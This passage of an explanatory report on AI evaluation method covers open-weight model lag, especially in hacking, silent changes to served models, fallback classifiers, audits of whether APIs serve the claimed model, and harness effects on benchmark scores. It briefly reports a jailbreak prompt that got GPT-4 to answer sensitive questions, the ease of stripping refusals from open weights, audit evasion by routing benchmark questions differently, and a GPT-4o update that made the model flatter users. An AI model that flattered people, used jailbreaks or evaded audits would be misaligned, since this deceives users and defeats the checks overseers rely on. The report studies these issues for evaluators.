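| CAISI's cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI's tests of general capability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | almost 7 months |

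GLM-5.2 has the shortest lag in the table, but it still wasn't close to the best closed model. It scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index when Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

AISI's two tests differ mainly in length. The 70 narrow tasks each require a specific skill, such as breaking into a website or working out what a compiled program does. In the simulated networks, a model has to carry out a whole attack. One attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has few networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan.

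### The estimates side by side

Estimates for other models and fields mostly fall in the same range. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, about eight months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's cybersecurity index to estimate the lag of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. The Decoder reported a study by Lyptus Research that measured time horizons on 291 hacking tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists the institute's work on the subject, includes a test in which models reason about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

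| Source and date | What it covers | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | Average on the ECI | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, January to May 2026 | Daily average on the ECI | 4 months (6 by exact scores) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks in five fields, some of them private | 8 months |
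| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar tests | 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| The Decoder on Lyptus Research, 2026 | Cyber | Time horizons | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about images | One benchmark | 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

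The lag in the Lyptus study means that open models could handle hacking tasks about half as long as closed models could, since the study found that closed models' horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The token budget made a larger difference. Raising it from two million to ten million tokens increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, equivalent to about ten months of progress at the same rate. An open model tested with a small budget could therefore appear much further behind than it is.

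It is hard to tell from these estimates whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch's average rose from three months to four, but that change is smaller than the two-month difference made by its choice of rule. AISI's estimate for cyber fell by two to three months from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for most of 2025, but the new estimate is based on only two open models. Epoch's gaps in points, about 7 in 2025 and 8 in 2026, come from different editions of the index. In October 2025 Epoch likened the 7 points to the distance between o3 and GPT-5, but in its May 2026 data those two models were only 3 points apart.

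In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using a single set of benchmarks for all years, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era of models.

### Do benchmarks flatter open models?

DeepSeek's own evaluations showed V4 Pro to be about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its set of tests beforehand, so it couldn't pick the ones where V4 Pro did badly. It also ran V4 Pro on hardware it rented and reproduced DeepSeek's score on one benchmark, which makes a faulty setup an unlikely explanation for the gap. The table gives some of CAISI's results.

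| Benchmark | Are the questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Yes | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 32% | 46% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% |

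V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 on the first two public tests and was 16 or 17 points behind on the private ones. DeepSeek may have trained it for the public tests, deliberately or by leaving their questions in the training data. Epoch AI has seen open models in general do worse on private benchmarks, so its four-month estimate of the lag may be too low.

But the private tests are also harder. Both models score 90% or more on the public mathematics and science tests, so even a clearly stronger model could score only a little higher. The hacking puzzles are public but hard, and V4 Pro was 14 points behind on them as well, so saturation of the easier tests probably explains part of the pattern. This is only modest evidence, because CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the puzzles.

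GLM-5.2 shows the same discrepancy. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8, and found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than even Opus 4.6.

Distillation could also make an open model look better on familiar tasks than on hard new ones. A model trained on a closed model's answers can learn from them only what they contain, and closed models' safeguards block many answers about hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the results of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which UK AISI and CAISI tested together in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the strongest closed models ran code of their choice on the target in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Less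 training in hacking could produce the same result, so the result doesn't establish that distillation was the cause.

The best evidence that open models' abilities are real comes from work outside benchmarks. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. Training for public tests alone would be unlikely to produce that result. Kimi K3 also completed AISI's 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven.

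Developers also use these models for ordinary work. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes AI researchers who were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because it was fast and simple to run. Cloutier and colleagues think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that drove Anthropic's growth. Such use is weaker evidence of equal ability, because customers may well choose a weaker model to save money. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2.

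Open models can therefore do valuable and dangerous work, but developers' own scores tend to understate how far behind they are. For V4 Pro, they understated the lag by six months. An independent test with private questions gives a much better estimate.

The claims about GLM-5.3 need the same care. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's results, in which the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws but trailed both at exploiting them. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview had arrived, five months after Mythos Preview was announced. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and has defended its restricted release of Mythos. Barry's lag of 6 to 7 months suggests that GLM-5.3 is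 less capable than Mythos Preview, because counting back from GLM-5.3's August launch gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

### When can a home computer run it?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but not everyone has the hardware to run it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, which few individuals own, although they can rent them. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated a separate lag for models that fit on a consumer graphics card and found that they matched frontier performance within a year.

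A rough check with newer data gives a similar result. In Epoch AI's table from May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released on 25 February 2026, has an ECI of 144.9. The table describes it as a hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters. Compressed to four bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming card. The first closed leader to score above 144.9 was o3, released about ten months earlier, in April 2025. The lag would be longer if compression made the model noticeably worse, and the score has an uncertainty interval of more than ten points.

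### Using the lag in an evaluation

A closed model's result can be used to estimate roughly when a similar capability may be freely available. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to eight months, a downloadable model of similar general ability would appear between January and May 2027, and one that runs on a home computer perhaps by September 2027. AISI calls the lag a window in which defenders can prepare. Once the weights are public, nobody can withdraw the model or monitor its use.

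The forecast assumes that open developers will match new advances as quickly as old ones. AISI cautions that GLM-5.2 had only matched models that came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026. If Barry's estimate is right, GLM-5.3 still had not matched those two by August.

A result for an open model shows roughly what the best closed models could do some months earlier. If researchers tested Kimi K2.6 on its release day, when it was about five months behind the best closed model, and published nine months later, their result would reflect the closed frontier of roughly fourteen months before publication. It would still be current evidence about Kimi K2.6 itself, which people can go on using for years.

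Refusals are weak evidence that an open model is safe. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests in CAISI's tests, but it never refused when the task was to develop an attack step by step. Anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals by further training or editing the parameters. Evaluators who want to know what an open model makes possible should measure its ability with the refusals removed.

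Researchers can repeat a test on an open model years later, which is a clear advantage, because the developer can't change or withdraw weights that others have already downloaded. Hosts may run the same model differently, so a repeat test needs the same weights, numerical precision, token limits and prompts. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores, for example, were 5% to 10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to format its answers.

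## Does a model name refer to the same system over time?

A model name often doesn't refer to the same system over time. OpenAI has offered several differently trained models under the name GPT-4o. A dated snapshot fixes only the trained model, so the provider can still change the instructions it adds to each request, the safety filters, the default settings, and the software and chips that run the model. All the examples in the table are real except the first.

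| What can change | Example | What a tester would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Alias target | "model-x" starts to point to a newer snapshot | A new model ID in the response, if the service returns the full ID |
| Post-training | OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year | Different answers under the same name |
| System prompt | Anthropic limited how much its coding tool, Claude Code, wrote between actions (April 2026) | Different behavior, without a notice |
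| Default reasoning effort | Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high to medium (March 2026) | Faster but sometimes worse work |
| Routing | Anthropic sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers (August 2025) | Occasional poor answers |
| Safety classifiers | A filter declines a request to Claude Fable 5, and Claude Opus 4.8 answers it | A refusal code, or a notice that the model changed |
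| Numerical precision | A company hosting an open model stores its parameters with fewer bits | Small shifts in wording that may take a statistical test to detect |
| Serving software | A compiler fault makes a model overlook its most likely next word (August 2025) | Errors that come and go |
| Retirement | The host Anyscale shut down its Llama service (August 2024) | Requests stop working |

Testers can avoid some of these changes by using a provider's API, which lets other programs send requests to a model. API users can usually choose a snapshot and write their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. In a chat app or coding tool, the provider writes the system prompt. Faults in routing or precision can affect API users as well as people using apps and coding tools.

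### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known dispute about a changing model began with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The paper initially tested whether the models could recognise prime numbers, using 500 numbers that were all prime. The March version of GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of them and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

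In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that GPT-4's lower score on a test of prime numbers was not evidence of lost ability. They gave the same March and June versions of the model 500 composite numbers. The March version seemed to call almost every number prime, and the June version almost every number composite. Because the original test contained only primes, this change in the model's usual guess looked like a collapse in accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which a model gains in pre-training, from behavior, which developers change cheaply and often through fine-tuning.

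Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their test. On this balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The choice of numbers therefore explains most of GPT-4's original 95-point fall, but 33 points remain. The June version of GPT-4 labelled about 99% of the numbers composite, so it was right about half the time. If the March version was as accurate on the primes as before, it must also have classified about 70% of the composites correctly to score 84.0%.

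This seems to conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's results, but they used harder composites, each a product of two primes with no factor below 30. About four-fifths of the composites in Chen and colleagues' range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so a model could get 70% of them right by spotting only the easiest factors.

Much of the remaining fall came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to the prompt, which asked it to think step by step. Its answers averaged 638 characters in March but only about four in June, enough for "[No]". Chen and colleagues also ran the test without that instruction, and did the same for a second task, counting the "happy" numbers in an interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.

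| GPT-4's accuracy | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Primes, asked to think step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Primes, not asked | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Happy numbers, asked to think step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Happy numbers, not asked | 27.0% | 32.0% |

Without the instruction, the June version was 9 points worse on primes but 5 points better on happy numbers. This pattern fits a change in behavior better than a general loss of mathematical ability. The pattern doesn't prove that the June version could still do the calculations, since it rarely wrote them out in these tests.

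The programming results depended on the scoring. On 50 easy problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks, against instructions. With the marks removed, the share of correct programs rose from 52% to 70%. A product that fed the answers straight into other software would still have broken.

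Many individual answers can also change while the average score stays fairly stable. GPT-4's score on medical licensing questions fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some answers change by chance, so Chen and colleagues ran the same snapshots twice on an opinion survey. GPT-3.5's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between March and June, 27% of its survey answers changed, far more than chance would explain.

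They could make these comparisons because OpenAI had kept both snapshots available. Without snapshots, outsiders have to infer updates from the scores. *ChatLog* (2023) followed ChatGPT over several months and found that its score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. Other scores jumped between June and July. The pattern suggests two updates with a stable period between them, but the scores alone can't show what OpenAI changed.

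### Updates that users could not see

Anyone who tested "GPT-4o in ChatGPT" in the last week of April 2025 might have used any of three systems. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rolled out an update on 24 and 25 April that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began returning everyone to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

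OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and "didn't proactively announce it." Its standard evaluations mostly looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery. Repeating a mathematics or programming benchmark would probably not have revealed the change either. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models.

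In spring 2026 Anthropic's coding tool became worse while the underlying model stayed the same. Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code to three changes, which also affected its Agent SDK, a toolkit that developers use to build their own agents:

- On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, the high setting had caused extreme delays for some users, and internal tests had shown only slightly worse results at medium. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
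- On 26 March it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful, as Willison (2026) notes on his blog.
- On 16 April it added a system prompt that limited responses between tool calls to 25 words. LeadDev reported that this measurably reduced coding quality and that Anthropic withdrew it after four days.

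Anthropic says the API was unaffected. Two teams could therefore have tested the same Claude model in March and got different results because one used the API and the other used Claude Code. A team that had recorded only the model name could not have explained the difference.

The most serious case for evaluators came with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model's 319-page system card, its safety documentation, described a safeguard that deliberately weakened some answers without telling the user. It applied when Fable 5 detected a request about advanced AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models. Willison quotes the methods listed in the card: changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or applying a small amount of extra training.

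A tester can count refusals, but an answer the provider has secretly weakened looks like an ordinary failure. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but the share could have been far higher in a test of AI research ability, which consists largely of the requests the safeguard targeted. Outside evaluators might have concluded that Fable 5 was poor at AI research, the work that worries them most.

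After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible within two days of the launch. In a statement that Willison reproduces, it said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them for weaknesses. Hidden ones could be narrower, it said, which allowed a quicker launch with few false alarms. Flagged requests would now fall back openly to Opus 4.8.

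The documentation changed as well. According to a changelog dated 11 June in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a previous version described the initial safeguards. Anthropic also corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on one benchmark, from "max" to "high". A study that takes a model's settings from a system card therefore needs the card's revision date.

### Faults in serving

A provider may serve a worse system without intending to change anything. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and offers it through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

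The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. From 5 August it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The peak was only 0.18% for the same model bought through Bedrock.

Suppose a model normally scores 80% on a 500-question benchmark but only 60% on the wrong servers. Both accuracy figures are invented. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, about four questions go to the wrong servers and the expected score falls by 0.16 points. At 16%, about 80 questions do and the score falls by 3.2 points. The score has a standard error of about 1.8 points from chance alone, so the smaller loss would easily go unnoticed in one run, and the larger one could too. Long conversations were more exposed because after one request reached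 a wrong server, follow-up requests usually went there too.

The second bug sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer. It affected three models on Anthropic's own API between 25 August and 2 September, but not the versions on other companies' platforms.

The third involved numerical precision. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token and then picks one at random, mostly from the likeliest. Some of the calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so different parts of the system could get different results for which token was likeliest, and that token sometimes disappeared from the options. Anthropic had worked around the problem in December 2024. In August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault in a fast method for finding the likeliest tokens. The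 fault appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together), and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's benchmarks missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen the errors. Outsiders knew even less at the time. On 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared, the company's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), announced that engineers had found the root causes. A technical post-mortem followed on 17 September. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. The post-mortem supports that claim for these incidents, but outsiders can't check whether it holds in general.

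### When another model answers

Anthropic now documents fallback to another model as a feature of Claude. *Refusals and fallback*, in its developer documentation, lists six models with safety classifiers that can decline a request: Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The classifiers cover hacking, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, and other harms. Legitimate work can also trigger them.

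On the API, a declined request returns a normal response marked "refusal", not an error message. The API doesn't switch models by default, but a developer can choose to have another model answer, and the response then names that model. In Anthropic's apps, switching is on by default and the user sees a notice, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The classifiers also check files and search results, so a web page that the model opens during a test can trigger a switch.

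How testers score refusals can matter more than the choice of model. In a hypothetical test of 100 hacking tasks, the classifiers decline 30, the requested model solves 56 of the other 70, and the fallback model solves 12 of the 30 declined tasks.

| Treatment of the 30 refusals | Score | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 56% | The requested model with its safeguards |
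| Let the fallback model answer | 68% | A service made up of two models |
| Leave them out | 80% | The requested model on requests that passed the filter |

None of these scores measures how good the requested model is at hacking without its safeguards. Some organisations can measure this more closely through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved users access to Opus 5 with fewer restrictions. Opus 5.5 isn't available in the program. As with version 5.2, Mythos 5 is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

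In long tasks, the model can also change partway through. If a developer has switched fallback on, Anthropic remembers for about an hour which model took over a conversation and may send later requests straight to it. These responses don't mark the handover, because no model declined those requests, but they do name the model that answered. Testers need to save that name for every turn. Otherwise, a 50-step task could start with Fable 5, switch to another model at step 5 and be recorded as a failure by Fable 5.

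Developers can name the fallback model or use the "default" setting, which follows Anthropic's current recommendation and so works like an alias. A named model is safer for a test that others should be able to repeat, and Inspect, UK AISI's software for running evaluations, has an option for naming the fallback model. Even with a named model, refusals may differ when the test is repeated, because Anthropic keeps adjusting its classifiers and is starting to consider how much it trusts each account.

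### Testing whether two services run the same model

Outsiders can't look at the parameters behind an API, but they can compare its answers with those of a known copy of the model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) use statistical tests to assess whether the two sets of answers come from the same distribution. Their main test has five steps.

1. Choose a set of prompts. They used 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages, which the model had to continue.
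2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from a reference copy, such as the published weights of a Llama model running on the testers' own computer.
3. Collect as many answers from the service, with the same settings.
4. For each prompt, compare every pair of answers position by position and count the matches. Then calculate:

   distance = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

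5. Shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, conclude that the two distributions differ.

With an average similarity of 0.30 within the reference answers, 0.34 within the service's answers and 0.27 between the groups, the distance is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.27 = 0.10. If both groups came from the same system, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. The test doesn't require knowing which answers are correct, so it also works for open-ended writing.

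In simulations, the test had a median success rate of 77.4% at detecting changes such as lower numerical precision or a hidden watermark, though it was weak at telling 32-bit from 16-bit precision. It always detected when a model was replaced by one from a different family, but it distinguished the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time. It could detect further training on 1,000 examples after a single pass through them, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were not.

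Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services through which nine companies offered four Llama models in summer 2024. They flagged a service only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights. They flagged eleven: all four from Perplexity, three of four from Amazon, two from Groq, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. At their significance level, the expected number of false alarms among 31 services was less than one. The most expensive single audit cost $0.93.

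A failed test doesn't show that a company cheated or that its version is worse. Larger distances were only moderately associated with larger differences in programming accuracy (R² = 0.39). Some deviations were still substantial, with Perplexity's Llama 3 8B about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could alter the answers, and one of them, Together, passed every test. Liang co-founded Together, which the paper declares as a conflict of interest. The paper also states that no tested provider saw the results before publication.

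### Partial substitution and missing references

A dishonest service can make detection much harder by replacing the model only some of the time. In Gao and colleagues' formula, the expected distance is proportional to the square of the share of answers replaced. If 10% of the answers come from another model, the distance is only 1% of what full replacement would produce. For the same reason, this test would have been little use against Anthropic's first bug. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, only two of 250 sampled answers would have come from the wrong servers.

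*API-TAIL* (2026) proposes a test for this kind of partial replacement. The auditor runs the promised model locally and calculates how likely it was to produce each answer that the service returned. The test has to allow for legitimate differences in sampling settings, default prompts and software, which providers choose themselves and often don't document. An auditor who compares the service with only one reference setup could mistake any of these differences for a different model. The method needs the model's weights, so it can't be used on closed models.

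When a reseller offers a closed model, an auditor can buy answers from the official API and compare the reseller's answers with them, as a partial substitute for a reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. It applied Gao and colleagues' test to eight model configurations from three such services. One service's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" both differed statistically from OpenAI's versions on mathematics and science questions. A second method, which identifies models by characteristic answers, gave consistent results. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the result covers only the sampled answers.

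*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses how providers could evade an audit by detecting benchmark questions and sending only those to the real model. Unpublished prompts that resemble ordinary work would make an audit harder to detect.

The official API of a closed model has no independent reference to check it against, so the best available reference is usually its own earlier answers. Testers can save answers from the day of their evaluation and compare them with new answers to the same prompts a few months later. A difference shows that something changed, but it could be the model, the system prompt or the sampling software, and the older answers may be the faulty ones. If Anthropic's API and Bedrock offer the same snapshot, comparing them could reveal a fault on one side, such as the stray characters of August 2025, but would miss a change that affected both at once.

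Providers could in principle attach a cryptographic proof to each answer showing that a particular model produced it. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to produce one such proof, even for a small image model. For now, outsiders depend on statistical tests and on what providers disclose.

### How long should old versions remain available?

Providers have good reasons to change live systems. Chen and colleagues found that when users added a well-known jailbreak prompt, GPT-4 answered 78% of sensitive questions in March 2023 and 31% in June. Anyone with access to the March snapshot could still exploit the weakness. Changes can also make a service faster or cheaper, or fix a compiler fault. Keeping an old model available also takes up chips that could serve newer ones.

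Researchers need old versions to check published results and to tell whether a new result reflects a new model or a new method. Businesses need them because their prompts may stop working after an update. In 2023 OpenAI kept snapshots for only a few months, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that this makes reproducible research very hard. In most of Iacono's journal articles, even the newest model was over a year old at publication, so if snapshots lasted only a few months, most readers could not have tested any of the models.

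Access can also end without warning. A US export-control directive made Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable on 12 June 2026, three days after their launch, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page that archives the system card. Fable 5 was evidently available again by September, when Epoch tested it on the Erdős problems. An evaluation half finished on 12 June would have had to wait, and its second half might have run under different safeguards.

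The security argument against keeping old models available is much weaker when access is limited to a small group of approved researchers than when it is open to everyone, because researchers could repeat a test without the public getting access to a model with known weaknesses. Running the models would still cost money, but a few research teams need far fewer chips than millions of customers. Researchers would also need a dated record of changes to prompts, classifiers and serving software, because any of these changes can alter a model's answers even if its stored parameters stay the same.

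Saved outputs help when the original service is gone. Gao and colleagues collected their samples from Anyscale before it closed its service in August 2024, so nobody can repeat that part of the audit. But they published a million answers from their experiments, which others can still use to check the analysis or try a better test.

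## How can results from different versions be compared?

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds AI tests, published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. If a harness can change one model's score that much, a gap between one version's March score and another's October score may be due mostly to different test conditions. Testers can separate the effect of the conditions from the difference between the models by running the old version again under the new conditions.

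### One model, two harnesses

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark's puzzles as turn-based games whose goals and rules a model has to discover. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among the players who completed it. The score compares a model's actions with that baseline, so Astra's 62.7% is not the percentage of levels it completed. Humans can solve all the games, but few people would get full marks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48%.

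A game can take hundreds of actions, so the model's memory matters. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. When the conversation grows long, this harness condenses the earlier parts (OpenAI calls this compaction) instead of dropping them. The table shows scores and costs from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* at six reasoning settings.

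| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 points |
| xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 points |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 points |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 points |
| low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 points |
| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 points |

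The two headline scores come from different settings, 62.7% from "max" and 99.9% from "high". When the setting is the same, the gap between the harnesses is 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high". The reasoning setting changed the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but by only 3 with the Provider Adapter. A study of reasoning effort could therefore find a large effect or almost none, depending on the harness.

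ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so small differences in the table, such as 99.9% against 98.6%, may be chance. Repeat runs would be needed to tell how much of the odd 18-point advantage of "none" over "low" is chance. The foundation's testing policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs exceeded that. Anyone comparing Astra with an earlier model should check how much the earlier model's run cost, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts unfinished tasks as incorrect.

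### Which harness is fair?

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models. It believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with that minimal interface. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human. It now also publishes Provider Adapter results, labelled separately.

OpenAI had objected to the Standard harness in July, before Astra's launch. It found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI recommends these settings for comparisons between models because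 ChatGPT and its coding product Codex use them.

OpenAI has a point, because using the same interface for every model can still put some at a disadvantage. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more performance when the harness discards that reasoning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface without features that Anthropic's already had. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted general settings that any API user can switch on. He acknowledged that different settings for different providers create "a potential parity issue" but found this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and cost.

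Chollet still rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. An experiment with Duke University, reported by The Decoder, supports this distinction. With a handmade harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The first score mostly reflected the designers' understanding of the game. Retained reasoning gives a model no such knowledge, so Astra's 99.9% is better evidence of the model's own ability.

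Both of Astra's scores are therefore legitimate, but each should be compared with scores obtained under the same conditions. News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the second score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site made this mistake in its own launch coverage. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, a gain of 55 points instead of 92.

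The claim that Sol beat Claude Opus 5 by 38.3% to 30.2% has the same flaw and another one. OpenAI ran Sol with its own settings on the public games, while Opus 5's score came from the official harness and the semi-private games on ARC Prize's leaderboard. ARC Prize expects models to score higher on the semi-private games, but with the official harness Sol did better on the public ones, 13.3% against 7.8%. There is therefore no simple way to convert a score on one set into a score on the other.

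Even a fair comparison on this benchmark has limits, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals. That is one reason ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI.

### Running the old version again

Suppose version A of a model scored 71% on a test in March and version B scored 78% in October. The testers updated their harness in between, so they run A again in October, and it scores 75%. The changed conditions then account for 4 of the 7 points, and the other 3 may reflect a difference between the versions. The October run of A is called an anchor. METR used anchors when it enlarged its task suite and retested some of the same models.

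A comparison of this kind has four steps:

1. Run A and B in the same week, on the same questions, with the same harness and scoring.
2. Give both versions the same budget in tokens or money. Matching the names of their reasoning settings is not enough. With the Standard harness, Astra's run at "medium" cost almost twice as much as its run at "max".
3. Run each version again at its best, with whatever general settings and features suit it, and report this result separately.
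4. Save the result on every question as well as the total.

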